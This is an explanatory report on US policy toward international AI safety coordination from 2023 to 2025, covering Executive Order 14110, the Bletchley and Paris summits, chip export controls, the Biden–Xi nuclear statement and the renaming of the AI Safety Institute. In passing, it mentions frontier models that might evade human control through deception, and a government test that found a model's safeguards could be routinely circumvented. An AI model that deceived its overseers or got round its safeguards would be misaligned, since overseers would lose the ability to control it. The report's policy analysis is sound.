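# US government policy on international AI safety coordination, 2023–2025, and what followed

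## Safety cooperation and chip controls under Biden, October 2023 to January 2025

International AI safety coordination means governments working together on the risks of AI through shared tests, statements, rules or warning channels. Between October 2023 and July 2025, the United States went from promoting this work, including with China, to describing AI as a race it had to win. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 directed US agencies to build safety arrangements abroad, and a year later Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Vice President JD Vance presented the new position at a summit in Paris that February, and in July the administration published an AI strategy titled "Winning the Race". By December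 2026 the US government still opposed global rules on AI but had opened talks with China about AI risks. The break between the two administrations was not entirely clean, because Biden's government was cutting China off from advanced AI chips during the same months in which it wanted China to sign safety statements.

### Terms and legal tools

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments singled these models out because people might misuse them and because the models might cause harm that no one intended. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls roughly the same models "dual-use foundation models", and its definition lists the dangers officials had in mind. Such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or evade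 human control through deception.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can direct them to use powers that Congress has already granted, and it can set deadlines. It cannot create new law, appropriate money or commit another country to anything, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Order 14110 included the standard provisions that agencies had to act within existing law and available funds, and that nobody gained a right to sue over it. Biden's international promises in the order therefore covered only how his own officials would act while he was in office.

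Arrangements between governments also vary in how binding they are. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international agreement on AI, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but signing without ratifying does not bring its duties into force. A political statement, such as a summit declaration, records what governments intend but is not legally binding. In technical cooperation, officials and scientists agree on test methods, run tests together and share results. This creates no legal duties either, though the methods and results may remain useful.

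### What the order asked for abroad

The last of the eight guiding principles in Section 2 of the order committed the government to working with "international allies and partners" on a framework for managing AI's risks. The government would also seek to promote safety and security "principles and actions with other nations, including our competitors". In 2023, "competitors" almost certainly meant China above all.

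The order does not mention competitors again. Section 11 turns the principle into assignments involving allies, partners and standards bodies, and no agency received the specific job of approaching a rival. The State Department was to lead the effort outside military and intelligence matters, and to encourage allies to back voluntary commitments like those US AI companies had made earlier in 2023. The Commerce Department had 270 days to plan its work on global technical standards, such as those for terminology, data handling and the verification of AI systems. Homeland Security also had 270 days to plan how to get other countries to adopt safety guidelines for power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The State Department and the US aid agency had a year to publish a playbook on AI in developing countries and a global research agenda. Nearly all of these tasks involved planning,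 publishing or persuading. The closest the section came to rules was an instruction to the State Department to develop "common regulatory and other accountability principles" for foreign nations, and Biden did not ask anyone to negotiate a treaty.

Private companies held most of the information about frontier models, so the US government had to obtain it before it could share it with partners. Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The reports were to cover how the company protected the model from theft and how it had performed in safety tests. The order did not provide for passing these reports to other governments, and the test results that the US government later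 shared came from tests that companies had accepted voluntarily. In the same section, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Two days after Biden signed the order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and agreed that many of AI's risks are "inherently international in nature".

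The declaration was not binding. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their safety plans. Their agenda for frontier AI was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective" national policies to address them, which could differ with national circumstances. They also promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. Who signed mattered more than what they promised, because the United States and China endorsed the same account of the risks, including loss of control of AI systems, at a time when they agreed on little else in technology.

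That week the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a technical body inside the federal standards agency NIST. Its main job was to evaluate the most advanced models and develop standards for testing them. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department also said the institute would coordinate with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations", beginning with Britain's. This was a purely American step, and it gave the government no power over companies, which let the institute test their models voluntarily. A year later the department reported that it had staffed the institute and gathered a safety consortium of about 280 members around it. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025.

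At the United Nations, the US sought broad support rather than technical depth. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, based on an American draft, without a vote, as Mishra reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. It links AI safety to economic development, and calls for helping poorer countries get access to the technology, respecting human rights, and adopting national measures to find and reduce risks before AI systems go into use.

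*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* points out that the resolution creates no rules, starts no process towards a binding agreement and proposes no form of international governance. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, therefore overstated its effect when she said that the members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". The Americans did succeed in spreading their own vocabulary. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the resolution's title comes from the title of Executive Order 14110.

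China brought its own resolution to the UN General Assembly that summer. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), adopted on 1 July, again without a vote, is about closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. More than 140 states sponsored it, including the US. Bloomberg (2024) called it "largely symbolic" and described it as the latest round of a contest between Beijing and Washington, whereas ABC News presented the two resolutions as evidence that the rivals were cooperating on first steps. Both readings fit the facts, because each government got the Assembly to endorse the subject it preferred to lead on and gave up almost nothing by supporting the other's text. Both resolutions were non-binding and dealt only with civilian AI.

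The most practical cooperative step, a network of national safety institutes, left China out. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan in May 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul, and her department set it out in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the US institute as chair. Its founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was also non-binding, since its members only "plan" to share research, work towards common testing practices, develop shared ways of interpreting test results and bring in other countries, mostly "as appropriate".

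Just before the meeting, the American and British institutes published results from a joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by the US company Anthropic. They had examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up against harmful requests. TIME reported that the testers found those safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". This was the first joint pre-deployment test by two governments, and a finding of that kind is more useful to a safety official than another declaration. The test depended entirely on Anthropic's consent. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo argued that nobody should release an AI system that governments could not certify as safe, though no US agency had the power to block a release on that ground. In the same speech, she assured the industry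 that her institute was "not a regulator".

### The chip controls and the race with China

Raimondo's department also ran the export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips, chip-making tools and related technology abroad. In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded by modifying its chips for the Chinese market to stay within the limits. On 17 October 2023, fifteen days before the Bletchley summit opened, the bureau tightened the limits to cover those chips too.

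Unlike all the cooperative measures, export controls are law. A company that ships a controlled chip without a licence faces penalties, regardless of its government's statements at summits.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, combined competition with cooperation. Its three objectives are to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to keep building an international framework for governing it. Much of the detail concerns the first objective. Biden warned of "losing ground to strategic competitors" and told agencies to speed up visas for foreign AI experts, clear the way for new data centres and guard American laboratories against espionage. He also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing and told it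 to try to test at least two frontier models before their release.

Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for international AI norms, including guidance on "engaging with competitors". Section 11 of the executive order had not included this assignment. The deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after he left office.

Biden's last major step on AI exports was also the broadest. On 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on the worldwide spread of AI, the latest in what Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) called a long series of restrictions. Earlier controls had aimed mostly at China, but this rule sorted nearly every country into groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) summarises them: adversaries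 such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had no access to the chips, exports to about 120 countries were capped, and 18 allies were exempt. Companies could avoid the caps by qualifying as approved data-centre operators, which required them to meet strict security terms. The rule also placed controls, for the first time, on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, so copying them in effect copies the model.

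The rule affected members of the safety network as well as China. Kenya and Singapore, which had joined the network in San Francisco eight weeks earlier, were not among the 18 exempt allies. The caps barely took effect. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

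### Could one government do both?

Biden's officials treated the two lines of policy as compatible. They explained their reasoning most fully in the White House memorandum, which presents American technological leadership as itself a contribution to safety because it benefits the world by "enabling like-minded entities to collectively mitigate the risks" of misuse and accidents. On this view, a country that leads can set the tests and standards that others adopt, and if it falls behind, governments with less concern for safety or human rights will set them. Biden therefore wanted to measure success by American leadership on global norms as well as by technical preeminence.

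The export officials linked export controls to AI safety more directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presents the January rule as a way to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models". It lists Raimondo's speech to the safety institutes among the public statements on the rule, although the speech does not mention export controls. The officials evidently regarded keeping chips and model weights out of the wrong hands as part of the same safety programme.

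That argument is strong for theft and deliberate misuse, because a terrorist group cannot misuse a model it cannot obtain. It is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, the dangers that had led China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, because denying chips to a Chinese laboratory does not make the models it still builds any safer. On the day Raimondo spoke in San Francisco, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that, according to TIME, was thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1, then a leading system for step-by-step reasoning. The network had no channel for asking how DeepSeek had tested it.

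The opposing view is that the restrictions undermined the cooperation. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made a version of this argument to reporters on the day the Chinese-led resolution passed. He was criticizing a proposed Treasury rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, but the same argument applies to chip controls. ABC News quoted him as saying that such measures would "divide the world" over the standards and rules governing AI. The resolution, which the United States had co-sponsored, calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and Fu did not think American policy provided one.

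The record up to January 2025 supports only part of this. China joined political statements despite the controls. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the second round of chip rules and co-sponsored the American resolution the following March. It held talks on AI with US officials in Geneva in May 2024, and Xi joined Biden in the nuclear statement in Lima that November. While denouncing the investment rule, Fu also thanked the US for its "positive role" and said he looked forward to closer cooperation. But the two countries built nothing like the joint testing that the US had with Britain.

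It is hard to say how much the controls contributed to that, because Washington had planned from the start to work with the institutes of allies and partners. In a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, stressed that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". Rivals also give up more in joint testing than in signing a declaration, because each side learns what the other's models can do. Two governments that both regarded AI as a source of military and economic power would have had reason to hesitate over that even without chip controls.

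## The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi took a year to agree on human control of nuclear weapons, even though the agreement did not require them to show each other what their countries' AI models could do. They published one short sentence, and most of the disagreement about its value concerns what it leaves out.

### From Woodside to Geneva

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to establish government talks on AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement in two sentences. In the American account, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the stated purpose of the talks was to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". Carnegie's analysts called the agreement modest because the form and content of the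 talks remained unclear, and they found the Chinese statement even vaguer. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), Biden also stressed that the two countries were in competition.

Officials took six months to hold the first round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer, who co-directs Carnegie's work on AI in China, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Chinese delegation therefore had a reason to hold back on safety until it got something in return, and the American technical experts could not bargain over chips. Singer writes that the idea of trading "chips for safety" was rejected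 in 2024 and should be rejected again.

The official list of participants does not fit this contrast neatly. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists China's science and technology ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator alongside its diplomats. A White House technology official and a State Department envoy led the American side, which also included people from Commerce, the department that ran the chip controls. The list does not name the individual Chinese officials, so Singer may still be right about their expertise.

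Singer's account of what each side wanted to discuss is better supported. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* describes the separate summaries that the two governments issued. Chinese officials protested against American "restrictions and pressure". The Americans complained about China's "misuse of AI", which suggests that they had not kept entirely to extreme risks either. The two governments held no second round of talks under Biden.

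On the day of the Geneva meeting, Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI at a Washington think tank, suggested strict human control of nuclear weapons as a narrower subject. In Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, he pointed out that the United States had pledged in 2022 always to keep a human "in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons, and that China's military had made no such pledge. Such control seemed to him "a low bar to clear".

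### What the two governments said in Lima

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. They signed no joint document, and each government published its own account. In the White House version, Biden and Xi "affirmed" that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and its connection to AI comes from the sentences before and after it. In the first, the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety. In the second, they stress the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The sentence on military AI covers far more technology than the nuclear one but does not rule out any use of it.

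China's foreign ministry published two differing accounts on the same day. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), contains the nuclear sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed", but omits the sentence on military AI and any mention of AI's risks. About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes all three points in nearly the same terms as the American text. Comparing only the first account with the American text would wrongly suggest that Beijing had declined to endorse the sentence on military AI.

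Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the agreement to reporters that day. When one asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not think it was imminent at all and was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House transcript. He was worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces".

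Sullivan also called it the first time that the United States and China had made this statement. The United States had already made its own pledge, so China's agreement was new, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes it as the first such statement by China. Another reporter recalled that Beijing had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul, which the reporter described as saying "no AI use in nuclear launches", and asked whether China had changed its position. Sullivan left that for the Chinese to answer and said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside.

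Xi objected to the export controls in Lima too, and Biden defended them. China therefore agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons without getting the easing of chip controls that, according to Singer, its officials had sought in Geneva.

### What the sentence covers and leaves open

A government relies on many people and machines before and after any decision to fire a nuclear weapon. Satellites and radars detect a possible launch, analysts interpret the signals, planners prepare targets and options, and a communications network carries the leader's order to the crews. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

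The Lima sentence applies only to one point in this chain, the decision to use the weapons. A system that fired automatically on detecting an attack would plainly violate it. The two leaders did not address AI in early warning, intelligence or targeting, although all three shape what a president believes when making that decision.

This gap is large because nuclear-armed states already use some AI techniques in their command systems, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024). The study warns that today's deep-learning models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, would bring different and larger problems. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes some of them. An enemy might corrupt a model's training data. The Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command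 systems, so an adversary's cyberattack on the conventional side could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Either problem could mislead a leader even if that leader kept full control of the final decision.

The United States shares a broader commitment with Britain and France. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on behalf of all three, restates that they will keep human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing", which has no equivalent in the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima, extends the commitment to warning and intelligence.

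The statement does not define "human control", and a hypothetical example shows how much that matters. Suppose satellites report missiles that will land in 20 minutes. An AI system takes two minutes to classify the report as an attack, with a probability of 98 per cent, and recommend launching before the missiles arrive. Aides need eight minutes to reach the president and connect the advisers, and a launch order takes five minutes to reach the crews. That leaves the president five minutes to approve or reject the recommendation.

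This arrangement complies with the Lima sentence because the system only recommends and a human decides. But the president cannot examine the raw signals in five minutes, and advisers reading the same screen are not an independent check. The figure of 98 per cent comes from the system itself, and nobody has records of real nuclear missile attacks to test it against. To reject the recommendation, the president would have to risk the country's survival on the system being wrong.

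Now suppose a second team, using different sensors and no AI, must give its own judgement before the president sees any recommendation. The president has far more control in this case, yet the Lima sentence does not distinguish between the two arrangements. The UN General Assembly later named the same dangers in its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, expressing concern about "shortened action and response windows" and listing "automation biases" among the weaknesses of AI. Automation bias usually means people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence.

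Biden and Xi also provided no means of verification. One would be hard to design, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect the software in a command bunker, and a government could change that software overnight.

### A cheap promise or a first step?

Sceptics can draw much of their case from the statement's supporters. Scharre had called the idea a low bar, and Sullivan conceded that nobody was close to letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States was restating its own policy; GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* points out that Biden's October memorandum already contained a related prohibition. Leaders also have little wish to hand that decision to a machine or to anyone else. On this view, both presidents promised what they would have done anyway, in words too vague for anyone to show that they had broken the promise.

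Sullivan defended the statement by saying that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there. China's earlier behaviour gives his argument some weight. GZERO Media reports that China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months, and Beijing would have had little reason to withhold the promise if it had considered it worthless. Sullivan avoided predicting further steps and said that whether China took any would be up to China.

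In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed next steps, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises. Sun would extend the understanding to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bring it into the UN. China and the United States would also add working procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, with "red lines" acceptable to both. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the two countries would mainly have to negotiate where to draw those red lines.

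Britain and France should be easy to include, since their existing commitment is broader than the Lima statement. Including Russia would be harder. So would agreeing on details, because each government would have to reveal something about how its command system works.

The sceptics describe more accurately what the statement did in 2024. Whether it was also a first step depended on what the governments did with it, and they did very little at first. When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a new AI dialogue, the two countries had held no formal talks on AI risks since Geneva.

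### The statement under Trump and the UN vote of 2025

When a reporter in Lima asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." The Trump administration restated the US policy of human control at the UN on 31 October 2025, in the joint statement with Britain and France, but that statement did not mention Lima or any understanding with China.

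The occasion was a vote on the resolution Mexico had drafted on AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament, approved it that day by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to the UN General Assembly record, the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. China abstained. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Central African Republic was the ninth opponent.

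The resolution takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other states to make similar ones, but it also goes well beyond that affirmation. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. A state could therefore stand by the Lima affirmation and still vote no, even though the resolution is not binding.

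The United States, the United Kingdom and France explained their vote by saying that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The resolution has a paragraph on benefits, but it concerns disarmament and its verification and barely covers how AI might make command systems safer. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records similar reservations from other governments. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland, which voted in favour, thought the text could have included more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt's delegate, by contrast, regretted that the nuclear-armed states had not supported the resolution despite Mexico's efforts to compromise with them.

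The United States used its harshest language that autumn about a resolution on military AI in general, promising in its *Explanation of vote* to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the nuclear resolutions has no such language about Mexico's text, and refers listeners to the joint statement with Britain and France. The American vote on Mexico's text may therefore not have been part of Trump's wider opposition to international rules on AI, although Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, treats it that way, calling it consistent with Trump's talk of a race for dominance.

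The voting suggests that possession of nuclear weapons mattered more than Trump's AI policy. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) observes that every nuclear-armed state opposed Mexico's resolution or abstained. Britain and France voted with the United States on nuclear command, but they sponsored the general resolution on military AI that the United States opposed. The United States had voted for a similar general text in 2024, under Biden, so its position on that issue changed between administrations. Mexico's resolution was new in 2025, so there is no Biden-era vote to compare, but Biden's diplomats might well have opposed it too.

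## The turn to competition, January to July 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110, on AI, was the 59th on the list. The rescission order's statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI.

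Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He described Biden's policies as barriers to innovation and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Meanwhile, they were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal. The order contains no instructions about allies, China or AI safety.

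### What lapsed and what survived

The revocation itself changed little at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argues that it had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed the tasks Biden set them. But in December 2024, Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* noted that agencies still owed the president a report due in January on global technical standards and cross-border risks to critical infrastructure. According to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, a guide by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Commerce Department had also proposed but not finalised two important reporting rules, one for frontier developers and one for cloud companies. Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped both.

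The AI Safety Institute survived because Commerce had created it under the department's long-standing powers. The chip controls also had a separate legal basis, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on 22 January that Trump had not yet taken a position on Biden's worldwide chip rule. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 remained in force, but Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind. The State Department's strategy on international AI norms was due midway through that review.

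The main loss for international AI safety coordination was the order directing US diplomats to build a shared framework with other governments. They could still discuss AI safety with those governments.

### Vance's speech in Paris

France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It had already moved the summit's focus away from safety before Vance said there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". France had named the meeting the AI Action Summit and given most of the programme to investment, jobs, culture and access for poorer countries.

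Vance made four main points in his speech, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the US would remain the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship, and that the administration would favour policies that used AI to create jobs.

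Vance aimed the second point mainly at Europe. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and its data protection law, the GDPR, which he said burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He warned governments considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies that the US "cannot and will not accept that". Neither law addresses the dangers of frontier AI. His complaint was largely about the treatment of American companies, and a government could have accepted all of it and still wanted joint safety tests.

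He came closer to the subject of safety when he said that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from companies that already dominated the market, so governments should ask whether a proposed safety rule would serve the public or the incumbent. The suspicion is reasonable, because large firms can absorb compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up. But it does not show that the risks are imaginary, and it is a weak objection to voluntary testing of the largest developers' models.

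Vance also warned against buying technology from authoritarian governments. He did not name China, but he mentioned subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment, and said that such a partnership meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". In line with Biden's export policy, he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities.

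The speech still supported some international cooperation. Vance said America wanted to partner with everyone in the room, and he called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. Near the end he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". Just before that, he had described holding a sabre that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable in the right ones. The comparison covers theft and misuse, but because a sabre cannot act against its owner's intentions, it leaves out loss of control, a risk the US and China had both acknowledged at Bletchley.

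The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a correction to a "fundamentally fear-based" approach under Biden. It argued that heavy regulation would weaken Western companies and let autocratic governments fill the gap, and that Vance was offering Europe a way to recover its place in technology. Europe's leaders already agreed in part. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the…’* that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who spoke after Vance had left, promised to cut red tape. She also said that AI needed people's confidence and had to be safe. French President Emmanuel Macron also favoured less red tape, according to DW, but insisted that some regulation was necessary for people to trust AI.

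Critics objected to the whole summit as much as to Vance. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the "extreme disappointment" of civil society groups that had welcomed the Bletchley meeting. They thought that frontier models had become far more capable since 2023 and that the need for safeguards had grown, but leaders were talking about speeding up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

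### The statement that the US and UK did not sign

Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories' broad priorities were wider access to AI, "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, environmental sustainability and better coordination of international governance. They praised the two earlier summits and reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. The statement contains little about frontier AI and sets no limits on it.

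The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That account is second-hand, but it matches Vance's speech and the language of Trump's first orders.

Britain gave a different reason for not signing. A government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the declaration but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and said too little about the harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following Washington, and Britain signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found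 it hard to see what in the declaration the government could disagree with. But the government's stated objection was close to that of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and had urged countries not to sign because it considered the declaration vague and unambitious.

Refusing to sign this text was therefore weak evidence that a government opposed safety cooperation. The list of signatories is more informative. Eight of the ten members of the network of safety institutes signed, and the two that did not, the United States and Britain, were the ones that had run joint tests of frontier models. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

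### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although the institute had never had the power to regulate.

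CAISI would remain inside NIST and continue the institute's basic work of making voluntary agreements with developers, testing their models and helping to write voluntary standards. Lutnick narrowed the tests to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording favours dangers that testers can already show, though it does not exclude loss of control. He also told CAISI to compare American and foreign systems and to look for backdoors and other hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI.

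The international part of the mandate changed most. In 2023 the institute was supposed to coordinate with similar bodies in allied and partner countries. Lutnick instead told CAISI to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensure American dominance of international standards. He did not mention the network the institute had chaired in San Francisco in his statement. CAISI could still compare testing methods with Britain or Japan, but its partners now had reason to wonder whether it was also lobbying them.

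Carvao (2025) described a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation and noted a contradiction in Lutnick's wording. Lutnick said CAISI would hold AI to national security standards but promised that standards would not limit innovators. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw CAISI as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name". Later events support MacKenzie's view on domestic testing. CAISI kept the institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI but renegotiated them to reflect Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with three more companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that these include testing before release.

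### The AI Action Plan's programme abroad

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The introduction begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the introduction with comments from the think tank's researchers. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the third pillar in full.

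The first aim is to export the US "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The reasoning is that countries which cannot buy American technology will buy from China and come to depend on it. On the same day, Trump signed an order to start this work, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It gave Commerce 90 days to create an export programme and invite groups of companies to propose complete packages. Each proposal had to name its target countries, explain who would build, own and run the data centres, include security measures for the models, and comply with export controls. The order did not require safety tests. The government could support the winners with loans, guarantees, investment and political risk insurance. The State Department was to help buyers create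 "pro-innovation" regulation, so the programme would promote American views on AI rules as well as American technology.

The administration also criticizes the AI work of international bodies, including the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. It says too many of these efforts promote burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or give way to Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan calls for the State and Commerce departments to use their positions in these bodies to argue for innovation and American values and against authoritarian influence. It does not propose leaving any of these bodies.

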